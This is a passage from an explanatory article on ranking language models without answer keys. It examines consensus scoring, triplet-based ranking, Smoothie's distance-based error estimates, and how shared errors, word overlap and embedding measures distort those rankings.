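Accuracies varied widely here too, by 11 to 58 points per dataset, mainly because the weakest model was far behind. Shared errors were probably common. On a dataset of emotion labels, Chen and colleagues report a ratio of 0.81 for Gemini, which means about 45% of the texts were consistent. But Gemini was only about 30% accurate. If both figures cover the same texts, Gemini and the student gave the same wrong label to at least 15% of them.

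### Eleven models with similar accuracies

The validation by de-Marcos and colleagues is a harder test because the models were closer together. They had eleven small and medium-sized models from six developers label 1,000 texts from each of four datasets, and ran one dataset with two prompts. They published each model's agreement with the majority vote and its accuracy against human labels, but mainly wanted to know whether the vote could replace those labels. The correlations below compare the model rankings from these two sets of scores. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement within the pool, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

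| Task | Range of accuracies | Consensus wrong | Krippendorff's alpha | Spearman's correlation | Consensus rank of the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of news articles | 81.4–91.3% | 12.6% | 0.90 | −0.01 | 10th |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 90.1–96.1% | 4.8% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 2nd |
| Types of encyclopedia entries | 88.5–98.7% | 1.5% | 0.93 | 0.97 | tied for 2nd |
| Purposes of citations, detailed prompt | 59.9–81.6% | 21.6% | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1st |
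| Purposes of citations, short prompt | 53.8–76.3% | 25.1% | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1st |

The encyclopedia task had the most accurate consensus and the best ranking. Its models formed two groups, with seven at 97.0% or above and four below 90%. The bound guarantees that consensus scoring separates the groups, since they are 7.3 points apart and 2d is 3 points. Separating the groups but ordering the models randomly within each would give a correlation of about 0.70, so the method also recovered much of the order within the groups.

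On the news task, the ranking was no better than a random order. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came tenth of eleven, while Grok 4.1 Fast came first with the sixth-highest accuracy. Grok ranked first because it repeated almost every error the consensus made. Its true error was 13.8% and its apparent error 2.6%, so by the error formula W + S must be 23.8%. W cannot exceed the consensus's own error of 12.6%, so Grok must have given the same wrong answer as the consensus on at least 11.2% of the articles.

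Gemini had a true error of 8.7% and an apparent error of 6.4%. By the same calculation, it was right and the consensus wrong on at least 3.9% of all articles, and the reverse was true on at most 1.3%. In most of its disagreements with the consensus, Gemini was therefore correct. Correct here means matching the human labels, which may contain errors. A story about a technology company could reasonably be labeled either business or technology, and Gemini may simply have matched the labelers' choices in such cases more often than the other models did.

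The ranking on the news task failed despite high agreement within the pool. De-Marcos and colleagues treat an alpha above 0.8 as a sign that the consensus can reliably replace human labels, and advise against using the consensus unless alpha is above 0.6. Alpha on the news task was well above that minimum, but the ranking was useless. On the short-prompt citation task, alpha was below the minimum and the consensus was wrong on a quarter of the items, yet the ranking was good. The weakest model on that task made errors on at least 21% of the items where the consensus was right, compared with at most 5% for the best model, and these errors affected the ranking more than the errors the models shared.

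They also suggest using agreement with the consensus to decide which models to drop from the pool or give less weight. On the news task, dropping the two models with the lowest agreement would have removed the least accurate model and the most accurate one.

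## How can three models show which of them is weakest?

Consensus scoring grades every model against one key built from the whole pool. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead start with groups of three models, called triplets. They reasoned that an expert can tell a knowledgeable person from a novice, and a knowledgeable person can tell an expert from a novice, so both can identify the novice. Each model in a triplet judges the other two, and the one that both others judge to be worse drops out. Repeating this with different triplets produces a ranking of the whole pool.

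### A single triplet

When answers are short, a program treats the judge's answers as the answer key, counts how many of them each of the other two models matches, and records a vote against the model with fewer matches. IBM's published code for the method skips questions on which those two models gave the same answer, which doesn't change the vote because each such question would add the same amount to both counts. If the counts are equal, the code favors whichever model comes first in its input.

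Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with three models, M1, M2 and M3, that answer five questions with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%. M3, the weakest, gives the same answer as M1 on two questions and as M2 on one. M1 and M2 give the same answer on at least three.

| Judge | Matches with the other two models | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (80%) | M2 at least 3, M3 2 | M3 |
| M2 (60%) | M1 at least 3, M3 1 | M3 |
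| M3 (40%) | M1 2, M2 1 | M2 |

M3 gets two votes and drops out. The weakest model also votes, and its vote may go against the leader. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, which have the same three accuracies, Z would vote against X because Z and Y share an error, but X and Y would still outvote Z.

The three agreement rates in a triplet determine all the votes. If M1 and M2 have the highest rate, each agrees more with the other than with M3, so M3 gets both of their votes for weakest and is dropped. M3 also has the lowest average agreement of the three, so ranking by average agreement would drop the same model. The two methods can differ only in how they combine results across a larger pool.

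This equivalence holds only if M1 matches M2 exactly as often as M2 matches M1. If the judges are models prompted for an opinion, each may vote against a different model, leaving the triplet with no clear loser.

### Why two models are not enough

Two models have only one agreement rate between them, so it can't show which is weaker. If they agree on 70% of the questions, the first could be 100% accurate and the second 70%, or the reverse. A third model adds two more rates, one with each of the first two models, and a difference between those rates can distinguish the first two.

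Rozza and colleagues proved that, for questions with at least three options, the answers of three models are in principle enough to determine how accurate each model is, not just their order. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, and that none of the three is exactly as accurate as guessing. It works even if all of them are worse than guessing.

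Pairwise agreement rates alone cannot identify the weakest model. Four-option models that are all 40% accurate agree with each other exactly as often as models that are all 10% accurate. The proof also uses how often all three models agree, which is 8.8% of the time at 40% accuracy and 8.2% at 10%. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take thousands of questions. The triplet test uses only the pairwise rates, so it has to assume that the models are competent.

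### Greedy triplet ranking

Dhurandhar and colleagues give two ways to build a ranking from triplets. The one that needs less computation, greedy triplet ranking, goes through the pool and repeatedly drops the model judged weakest in a triplet. Suppose five models have the true order A, B, C, D, E, the program receives them in the order C, E, A, D, B, and it drops the right model each time.

1. The first triplet is C, E and A. E drops out.
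2. D joins C and A, and drops out.
3. B joins C and A, and C drops out. A and B take the first two places, in random order.
4. The three models that dropped out, C, E and D, form a new triplet. E drops out again.
5. The model in first place judges C and D and finds C closer to its own answers. C takes third place and D fourth.
6. E is the only model left and takes fifth place.

If two models remain at the end, the first-place model ranks them too. When a triplet has no clear loser, the newest member drops out.

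The first pass through n models takes n − 2 triplets, the second takes n − 4, and so on, for a total of about n²/4. Ten models need 20 triplets and forty need 380. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest an even faster version, in which the top two models from the first pass rank all the others.

The drawback of these savings is that each result in the first pass is final. If the leader loses one triplet in that pass, it cannot finish higher than third, however well it would have done against the rest of the pool.

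### Full triplet ranking

Full triplet ranking uses every possible triplet and gives more weight to judges that rank well themselves. It compares the models in pairs, with all the other models as judges. Let y_ijk be 1 if judge k prefers model i to model j and 0 otherwise, and let r_k be the judge's reputation, which starts at 1 for every model. The support for i over j in a pool of n models is

m_ij = (1/n) Σ_k y_ijk r_k.

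Model i beats model j if m_ij is at least m_ji, so both get credit for a tie. A model's new reputation is the share of the other models that it beats. The program then recounts the votes with the new reputations, and repeats this until the reputations barely change between rounds.

As an example, take four models with these invented agreement rates:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 58% | 45% |
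| B | | 52% | 50% |
| C | | | 40% |

The judges are unanimous on every pair except A and B. C agrees more with A than with B (58% against 52%), while D agrees more with B (50% against 45%). In the first round these votes count equally, so A and B tie and both get credit.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reputation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
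| After round 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

D beat no other model in the first round, so its vote has no weight in the second. C's vote then decides the contest in favor of A. The third round changes nothing, and the final order is A, B, C, D.

Reputations are unlikely to indicate how far apart the models are in performance, though Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest they might. As in the example, the reputations are evenly spaced whenever the pairwise results form a consistent order without ties, whether the models differ by one point of accuracy or by thirty.

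The number of triplets grows with the cube of the pool size, from 120 for ten models to 9,880 for forty. This hardly matters with exact answers, because a program can read every vote from a table of agreement rates, which has only 780 entries for forty models. It matters when each comparison requires running another model. Dhurandhar and colleagues abandoned a test that used a language model to estimate whether one summary implied another, because it was too expensive.

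### A condition that guarantees the right result

Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that a triplet always drops the right model if the weakest one is far enough behind. Let the three accuracies be a_i > a_j > a_k, and let no two of the models make a shared error on more than a share m of the questions. Models i and j both vote against k if

a_k < a_i + a_j − 1 − m.

The proof compares the lowest possible agreement between the two better models with the highest possible agreement between either of them and the weakest.

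- Model i is wrong on a share 1 − a_i of the questions. Even if j is right on all of those, j must also be right on at least a_j − (1 − a_i) = a_i + a_j − 1 of the questions where i is right. The two models therefore agree at least that often.
- Model k can match i on at most a_k of the questions with a correct answer, and on at most m with a wrong one. Its agreement with i is therefore at most a_k + m, and the same limit applies to its agreement with j.

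If the second quantity is smaller than the first, i and j agree more with each other than either does with k.

The condition is simpler when written with error rates. With e = 1 − a for each model, it becomes

e_k > e_i + e_j + m.

The weakest model must make more errors than the other two combined, with a margin of m.

Even the 80/60/40 example fails this test. The error rates are 20%, 40% and 60%, and 60% is not greater than 20% + 40%, even if m is zero. The vote could go wrong if M2 is right on the one question that M1 misses, because only two of M2's three correct answers would then match M1's. If M1 is also right on both questions that M3 gets right, M3 would match M1 on two questions as well, and M1's vote would be a tie.

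The condition is strict because it must hold for every possible arrangement of right and wrong answers. If each question has four options and errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong ones, then at these accuracies M1 and M2 agree 50.7% of the time, M1 and M3 36.0%, and M2 and M3 32.0%. On a long test, the triplet comparison would almost certainly drop M3. Under those assumptions, the weakest model can be identified as long as the other two beat guessing, even if it is close behind them.

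### How many models can satisfy the condition?

A whole ranking is guaranteed only if the condition holds for every triplet in the pool. From the third-best model onward, each model's error rate must exceed the sum of the next two lower rates. The minimum error rates therefore grow as in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two.

Suppose the two best models have error rates of 5% and 6% and no models share errors. The third must then be above 11%, the fourth above 17%, the fifth above 28%, the sixth above 45% and the seventh above 73%. An eighth would have to be above 118%, which is impossible, so the guarantee can cover at most seven models. If m is five percentage points, it can cover at most six.

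Accuracies in real pools of models are much closer together. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* reports accuracies of 59.7–72.0% on one dataset and 71.2–85.3% on another. On the first, any two of the 32 models have combined error rates of at least 56%, but the weakest model's error rate is 40.3%. On the second, the figures are 29.4% and 28.8%. No triplet on either dataset meets the condition, even when m is zero.

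When the condition does hold throughout the pool, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that greedy triplet ranking gives the correct order, except that the top two models may be swapped with probability one half. They suggest using the last triplet of the first pass to order these two. The order would then depend on the vote of the model that had just dropped out, and the condition does not guarantee that this vote is right, so the proof still doesn't identify the best model. They offer no guarantee for full triplet ranking, which is harder to analyze because the weights change from round to round.

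### Tests on summaries

Their main experiment used the outputs of 40 models on two sets of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Each set had 1,000 articles in three variants, for 3,000 prompts. They ranked pools of 5 to 15 models drawn from the 40, never all of them at once, and repeated each setting ten times.

The judges compared summaries by ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in pairs of neighboring words. Dhurandhar and colleagues adapted consensus scoring to free text as a baseline, using the 256 most frequent bigrams (pairs of neighboring units) in all the models' outputs as the common answer. The table shows their results with 3,000 prompts. The last row gives the values expected from shuffling, calculated with the usual formulas and averaged over the seven pool sizes.

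| Method | Rank-biased overlap, CNN/Daily Mail | Rank-biased overlap, XSum | Average precision at 5, CNN/Daily Mail | Average precision at 5, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full triplet ranking | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Greedy triplet ranking | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Most common answer | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Random order | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The triplet methods clearly found some of the true order, but their lead over the baseline means little because the baseline did no better than shuffling. A long summary contains more of the 256 frequent bigrams than a short one, so the baseline may have ranked models higher for writing longer summaries. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is not a natural method for free text.

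Another problem is that the true order here comes from the ROUGE-2 overlap between each model's summaries and a reference summary, not from human ratings of quality. The experiment therefore shows that models whose wording resembles other models' wording also tend to resemble the reference. A model that wrote excellent summaries in unusual words would rank low on both measures, and that agreement would count as a success for the method.

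More prompts helped, especially for full triplet ranking, whose average precision on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.68 with 100 prompts. Full triplet ranking did very well when the researchers chose models evenly from the whole range of performance. When they chose models that performed similarly, all three methods did worse and the triplet methods lost their advantage.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also report that rankings got worse as the pool of models grew. Some of this decline comes from the measure they used, rank-biased overlap, which for a random order falls from about 0.90 with five models to 0.72 with fifteen.

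### Comparison with a trained grader

The researchers also compared the triplet methods with Prometheus-2, the trained grader. Prometheus-2 compared pairs of summaries of 50 articles, written by ten randomly chosen models, and picked the better summary in each pair. The researchers then ranked the models by how often their summaries won.

| Method | Rank-biased overlap | Average precision at 3 | Average precision at 5 |
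|---|---|---|---|
| Full triplet ranking | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Greedy triplet ranking | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Prometheus-2 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Most common answer | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Random order | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Both triplet methods beat the grader, Prometheus-2, at finding the top five models, but full triplet ranking was no better than chance at finding the top three. The comparison also put Prometheus-2 at a disadvantage because the true order again depended on word overlap with a reference. The triplet methods measure word overlap between models' outputs, but Prometheus-2 was not asked to consider it, so its poor score does not show that it misjudged the quality of the summaries.

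### Simulated multiple choice

Dhurandhar and colleagues simulated models with accuracies between 10% and 90% answering 100 or 500 multiple-choice questions with 2 to 50 options. The consensus baseline was competitive here because the most common answer to a multiple-choice question is easy to find. When the best model was 90% accurate, full triplet ranking and the baseline both had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for greedy triplet ranking. When the best model was 50% accurate, the averages were 0.83 for full triplet ranking, 0.82 for the baseline and 0.72 for greedy triplet ranking.

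All three methods did very badly when questions had only two possible answers. Dhurandhar and colleagues attribute this to shared errors. When two weak models both wrongly answer "no", their agreement raises both models' rankings.

The agreement formula suggests a more specific cause. In one of the tests that showed the failure, the best of 25 models was 50% accurate on questions with two options, so no model was better than guessing. As explained earlier, agreement tends to rank such a pool in reverse order. Having few options doesn't cause the failure by itself, since agreement ranked the doctors and forecasters in the study by Kurvers and colleagues well on yes/no decisions.

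To imitate errors in comparing free text, the researchers randomly reversed some of the program's results on whether two answers matched, using pools of ten models and 50 questions. The consensus baseline deteriorated quickly. Both triplet methods held up better at low and medium levels of noise, and full triplet ranking was the most robust. One likely reason is that full triplet ranking uses the other eight models to judge each pair, so random mistakes partly cancel out.

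As described, these simulations made the task easier in one important respect, because they left out the strong tendency of real models to miss the same questions.

### A test against human preferences

Only one of the experiments used human judgments as the truth. It compared a pretrained model (PT) and three versions fine-tuned for different moral objectives (M1, M2 and M3). Three people read the four models' responses to 100 prompts and chose the best response to each. Their choices gave the order M1, M2, M3, PT, and full triplet ranking gave M1, M3, M2, PT.

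Dhurandhar and colleagues stress that the method identified the best and worst models, and say they were told that the middle two were close. A random ordering of four models would place both the best and the worst correctly one time in twelve. Last place was also fairly predictable, since PT was the only model without the fine-tuning. The result is encouraging, but it is a single ranking of four closely related models.

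### Results on real benchmark answers

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonerRank*, tested both triplet methods on real models' answers to three benchmarks: MMLU (broad knowledge), seven reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and GSM8K (grade-school math). They scored the rankings with a version of rank-biased overlap that weights all depths equally, so a random order scores slightly above 0.5. Each cell below gives this overlap, followed by the share of the true top three that the method placed in its own top three.

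| Benchmark | Models | Most common answer | Full triplet ranking | Greedy triplet ranking | Random order (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14 | 0.80, 61% | 0.78, 53% | 0.77, 47% | 0.54, 21% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 14 | 0.72, 52% | 0.53, 29% | 0.58, 48% | 0.54, 21% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0.51, 33% | 0.61, 33% | 0.56, 33% | 0.55, 30% |

On MMLU, all three methods recovered much of the order, and plain consensus scoring did slightly better than the other two. On BIG-Bench Hard, full triplet ranking was close to random. With 16 models it did even worse, correctly identifying only one of the 21 top-three places across the seven tasks.

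Zhang and colleagues think that triplets struggle when models differ widely in performance. This is hard to reconcile with the summarization tests, where full triplet ranking did best on widely spread models. Large gaps also make the sufficient condition easier to meet. Two of the seven tasks (evaluating true-or-false expressions and recognizing invalid arguments) have only two possible answers, which may have hurt triplet ranking. But that should have hurt consensus scoring too, which did much better on the same answers.

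The GSM8K results are also puzzling. Agreement should work well there because wrong numerical answers can differ in many ways. The consensus of Liu's four models was also rarely wrong on this benchmark. Perhaps the program failed to match some equal answers written in different formats.

Zhang and colleagues' own method scored higher on all three benchmarks. It first ranks models by how well they follow a prescribed format and how closely their reasoning steps resemble one another, then grades all the models against the consensus of the top K. On MMLU with 16 models, the overlap ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on K. Without an answer key, a user would have no direct way to tell which K was best.

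### When two models overrule the third

Zhang and colleagues also object that two models with the same biases can systematically outvote the third, which they call a "Triplet Kangaroo Court". This can happen because the rule keeps the closest pair, and a pair can be close because of shared errors as well as shared knowledge.

The most obvious danger is related models, which can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found two Llama models, one of them a vision model built on a related text model, that chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both missed. Suppose two such models are each 70% accurate and miss the same questions. They agree on about 99% of all questions. A third model that is 85% accurate can agree with either of them on at most 85%, because they can both be right on at most 70% of the questions and share an error on at most 15%. Comparing the three will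 therefore lead to dropping the best model, however many questions there are.

In full triplet ranking, the two related models are only two of many judges, so unrelated models may outvote them. In greedy triplet ranking, one such triplet in the first pass is enough to keep the leader out of the top two.

### Later methods with weighted judges

Xu and colleagues object that greedy triplet ranking ignores differences between judges, and that the reputations in full triplet ranking are a rule of thumb with no margin of error for the result. They replace both with a probability model in which a judge is more likely to prefer the better of two models as the gap in quality grows. The method estimates the quality of the models together with each judge's sensitivity, which is how quickly this probability rises with the gap. The judges do not have to belong to the pool.

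The method produces confidence intervals for the models' scores. In simulations that followed the method's own assumptions, with judges of differing sensitivity, the intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, as they should. A standard model that treated all judges alike did worse, and its intervals missed the true score more often as the data grew. Xu and colleagues caution that a judge's estimated sensitivity is relative to the ranking the method has learned and does not measure whether the judge is objectively correct.

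Apartsin and Aperstein also weight judges, by how well they agree with the rest of the panel. On thirteen models ranging from GPT-4o to a small Llama, this weighting raised the Spearman correlation with the true order from 0.88 to 0.92. Giving more weight instead to questions that separate the models raised it to 0.94, and using both weights raised it to 0.95. When they added a judge that voted at random, the unweighted correlation fell to 0.85, while the weighted method gave the new judge no weight and stayed at 0.95. A random judge is easy to detect this way because it agrees with the others only by chance, unlike a judge that makes the same mistakes as the rest of the panel.

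## How is agreement measured when answers are free text?

Two good summaries of the same article almost never match word for word, and the same goes for explanations and conversational replies. Counting only exact matches would give nearly every pair of models zero agreement, so a program has to measure how similar their outputs are.

Even short answers match less often when models write them than when they choose from a list. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) compared the two formats using an agreement score that corrects for chance. One version of Gemma scored 0.67 with four options and 0.30 with open answers. Chance produces 25% agreement with four options but at most 0.6% with open answers. Matches between written answers are therefore stronger evidence than matches between multiple-choice answers, but there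 are fewer of them.

The consensus answer also needs a new definition, because no output is the most frequent when all of them differ. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) extends majority voting to open-ended text by choosing the output that best represents the dominant meaning in a set.

### Word overlap

The summarization tests of triplet ranking use ROUGE-2, one of the ROUGE measures, which count the words or word sequences that two texts share. The usual ROUGE-2 score is twice the number of shared pairs of neighboring words, divided by the total number of such pairs in both texts.

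The invented sentence "The drug is safe for children under 12 years old" has nine such pairs. The table compares it with three others.

| Other sentence | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe for children under 12 years old | 8 | 84% |
| The drug is safe for children under 2 years old | 7 | 78% |
| Children under 12 can take the drug without harm | 3 | 35% |

The only sentence with the same meaning gets the lowest score. ROUGE measures shared phrasing, so it can give a high score to answers that disagree. A negation or a changed number removes only one or two matching word pairs, and in a long summary this would lower the score too little to notice.

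Differences in length also lower the score. If a short answer has 10 word pairs and a long answer contains all of them among its 90, they score only 20%. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers detect false statements by language models, compared models' answers with short reference answers. Model answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently scored below 0.3, the usual threshold for counting an answer as correct, whether or not they were right. In a pool of models, a terse model would appear to disagree with the rest simply because its answers were shorter.

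### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs compare embeddings by their distance or by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so both measures rank pairs of texts from most to least similar in the same order.

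Embeddings can match a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but they mainly reflect a text's topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested several embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". One model rated the sentence more similar to its negation (0.94) than to a paraphrase (0.82).

Cao then tested whether embedding models place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a negated version. all-mpnet-base-v2 picked the paraphrase 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder test that combined negations with antonyms, it was right 31% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. The best model in the study, built on a larger language model, reached 82% on the harder test, so the weakness varies between embedding models.

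Long texts make a small change harder to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98, which halved the squared distance by the formula above. Numbers raise a similar concern, and *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) examines how well current embedding models capture them in whole sentences.

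Embeddings do much better when someone can list the possible answers. *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) used embedding distances to match models' free text to a set of target answers, and agreed with human annotators 96% of the time. A ranking method could match outputs to labels this way in a classification task and then check whether the labels are identical, but it couldn't do this for summaries, because nobody can list all the possible ones.

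### Entailment and probability

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. Two answers agree if each implies the other. This test is less dependable in practice than it should be in principle, where it would catch errors the other measures miss: a drug that is safe for children under 2 may not be safe at 11, and "safe" contradicts "not safe". Cao cites earlier work in which language models still had trouble with negation after extra training on sentences that contained it.

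Requiring implication in both directions can also be too strict. Two accurate summaries that include different facts from an article do not imply each other, so the test would count them as disagreeing. Requiring only one direction is too lenient on vague answers, because many specific answers imply them. The test would count a model that writes "the drug has some side effects" as agreeing with every model that names a specific side effect.

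Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the amount of computation is also an obstacle. Comparing 40 models on 3,000 prompts with embeddings takes 120,000 of them, one for each output. Testing every pair of outputs from the same prompt in both directions takes 4.68 million runs of the entailment model.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to score one model's answer instead of comparing two outputs. It measures the probability the second model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A low average probability counts as disagreement. A wrong number might produce only one very improbable token, which has little effect on the average in a long answer. Unusual wording also lowers the average.

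### Do better measures of meaning track correctness better?

*The Illusion of Progress* compared several measures on short factual questions. Two models answered the questions, and GPT-4o mini labeled each answer as right or wrong. The researchers then measured how similar each answer was to a reference. The figures below give the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

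| Measure | What it compares | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Words | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of words in context | 0.769 | 0.730 |
| SummaC | Entailment | 0.782 | 0.778 |

Word overlap did best, even though it is the crudest of the three. This is probably because the reference was often just a name or a date, so an answer that shared words with it usually contained the right fact. The result is a poor guide for longer texts, because two models' summaries can share many words that have nothing to do with whether either is accurate.

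*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo et al., 2026) scores answers of several sentences partly by their overlap with other models' outputs. Nine models wrote 18,274 reference answers to 50 questions in Khmer. Two thirds of a model's score came from how many short character sequences its answers shared with the references, and the rest came from keyword rules that a native speaker's answers helped define. On 240 answers that a native speaker also rated, the benchmark's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with the speaker's ranking.

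However, when two answers to the same question both came from frontier models, the scores were close to chance at picking the better one. Most of the 0.94 must therefore come from separating strong models from weak ones. The overlap scores also penalize content that is rare in the references, including correct facts that the other models omitted. Including a model's own answers among the references raised its score, much as a model's own vote inflates its consensus score, so Loem and colleagues excluded those answers.

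### Smoothie: estimating errors from distances

*SMOOTHIE* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the most developed method for ranking models by the distances between their outputs. The method was designed for routing, which means choosing which of several models should handle an input. One version, Smoothie-Global, gives each model a single score for a whole dataset, so it also ranks the models.

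The method assumes that every input has an unknown true output, and that the embedding of a model's output is the embedding of the true output plus an error. It also assumes that the errors average zero and are independent across models. Let e_i, the size of model i's error, be the expected squared distance between its output and the true output. Let d_ij be the expected squared distance between the outputs of models i and j.

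The true output is the same for both models, so the difference between their outputs is the difference between their errors. Squaring it and taking the average gives

d_ij = e_i + e_j − 2c_ij,

where c_ij is the covariance of the two errors, summed over the dimensions of the embedding. It is positive when the two models tend to miss in the same direction. Independence makes it zero, which leaves d_ij = e_i + e_j.

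One distance cannot determine two unknown error sizes, but three models give three distances and three unknowns. The solution is

e_i = (d_ij + d_ik − d_jk)/2.

The sum d_ij + d_ik contains model i's error twice and each of the others once. Subtracting d_jk removes the others.

Suppose models A, B and C have error sizes of 1, 2 and 3. The distances are then 3 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 5 between B and C. The formula gives (3 + 4 − 5)/2 = 1 for A, (3 + 5 − 4)/2 = 2 for B and (4 + 5 − 3)/2 = 3 for C, which are the true values.

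Smoothie converts model i's error size, e_i, into a quality score by dividing the number of dimensions by 2e_i, so a smaller error gives a higher score. In a pool of more than three models, it calculates a score for model i with every pair of other models and averages the results.

Smoothie assumes that each input has a single true output. A factual question may have one right answer, but an article has many good summaries, and Smoothie treats the differences between them as errors. It also treats differences in style as errors. If B and C both open with the same polite preamble and the true output has none, their errors have a positive covariance even if they share no facts.

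### What happens when two models share errors

If the errors of B and C have a covariance of 1.5 and A's errors remain independent of both, the distance between B and C falls from 5 to 2 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 2, and the other two distances stay the same.

| Model | True error size | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | (3 + 4 − 2)/2 = 2.5 |
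| B | 2 | 2 | (3 + 2 − 4)/2 = 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | (4 + 2 − 3)/2 = 1.5 |

The best model now comes last. Nothing about A's outputs has changed, and more data would not help, because the distances are exact.

In general, the formula returns e_i − c_ij − c_ik + c_jk instead of e_i. The covariance between the errors of B and C lowers both of their estimates and raises A's by the same amount. In this example, A loses first place once that covariance exceeds 0.5 (a correlation of only 0.20) and falls to last place once it exceeds 1 (a correlation of 0.41).

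If all three pairs have the same covariance, every estimate falls by that amount and the order stays correct. Errors that the whole pool shares equally therefore don't change the ranking, as in consensus scoring. Shared errors distort the ranking when some models have more of them in common with each other than with the rest.

### How Smoothie differs from average agreement

Smoothie always ranks three models in the same order as average agreement does. For models A, B and C, A's estimated error minus B's is d_AC − d_BC, which is also the difference between A's and B's total distances to the other two models. So whichever has the smaller estimated error is also closer to the others on average.

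The same would hold in a pool of any size if Smoothie averaged the error estimates. Instead, it averages the scores, which are reciprocals of the estimates, so an estimate of 0.1 contributes as much to a model's score as ten estimates of 1. Two nearly identical models get estimates close to zero whenever the formula combines them, so averaging the scores favors such models even more than average agreement does.

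Guha and colleagues describe their method, Smoothie, as a slightly modified and more general form of an older one that selects the output most similar to the others. A survey, *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), also groups Smoothie with methods based on the principle of majority voting. Smoothie's equations give its estimates a scale, which average agreement lacks, but that scale is meaningful only if the errors are independent.

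### Tests of Smoothie

Guha and colleagues' main test covered seven tasks: two in summarization, two in turning data into text, and one each in reading comprehension, factual recall and extracting legal definitions. They ran one pool of four models with about 3 billion parameters and another of five with about 7 billion. They also tried two general instruction sets, AlpacaEval and MixInstruct, and the math problems in GSM8K. All embeddings came from all-mpnet-base-v2, which did no better than guessing on Cao's harder negation test.

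| Test | Models in each pool | Spearman's correlation | Best model ranked first | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven generation tasks, two pools | 4 or 5 | 0.72 (average) | 9 of 14 | about 3 |
| AlpacaEval, ten random pools | 5 | 0.46 | 8 of 10 | 2 |
| MixInstruct | 11 | 0.94 | 1 of 1 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | 3 | not reported | 1 of 1 | 0.3 |

On AlpacaEval, Smoothie found the best model in eight of ten pools of models, although its ranking correlated only moderately with the true ranking. The pools were all drawn from the same ten models, so they overlapped heavily, and a few easily identified winners could account for much of the success. When Guha and colleagues corrected the true ranking for answer length, Smoothie found the best model in seven pools.

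They also combined the nine models from the two main pools and drew 50 random pools of four to seven models, which gave 350 cases across the seven tasks. Smoothie ranked the best model first in 211 cases (60%) and one of the best two first in 292 (83%). A random choice would find the best model in 50 to 88 cases, depending on pool size. Many of these pools mixed models of very different sizes, which probably made the best one easier to find than it would be among models of similar quality.

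The true rankings are also imperfect. On the four summarization and data-to-text tasks, quality was measured by ROUGE-2 overlap with a reference, so the result has the same limitation as the summarization tests of triplet ranking. On the other three tasks, an output counted as correct if it contained the right answer, which favors models that write more.

Guha and colleagues compared Smoothie's choice with the model that did best on 50 labeled examples. Smoothie's choice scored higher in 9 of the 14 cases, but its largest lead was 2.5 points. In its worst case, factual recall with the smaller models, it scored 6.6 points lower and did slightly worse than choosing at random. Someone who can label 50 examples would take less risk by using those labels.

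### Separate scores for each kind of input

One model may be better at summaries and another at factual questions, which a single ranking doesn't show. Smoothie-Local therefore estimates the models' scores separately for each input.

1. It uses embeddings to find the other inputs in the dataset that are most similar to the current one.
2. It averages the squared distances between the models' outputs over those neighboring inputs only.
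3. It solves the same equations with these local distances and chooses the model with the highest score.

To test this, Guha and colleagues mixed reading comprehension, factual recall and legal definitions into one dataset.

| Method | Accuracy, smaller models | Accuracy, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| Smoothie-Global | 51.3% | 66.5% |
| Best single model | 52.3% | 73.2% |
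| Smoothie-Local | 58.7% | 75.0% |

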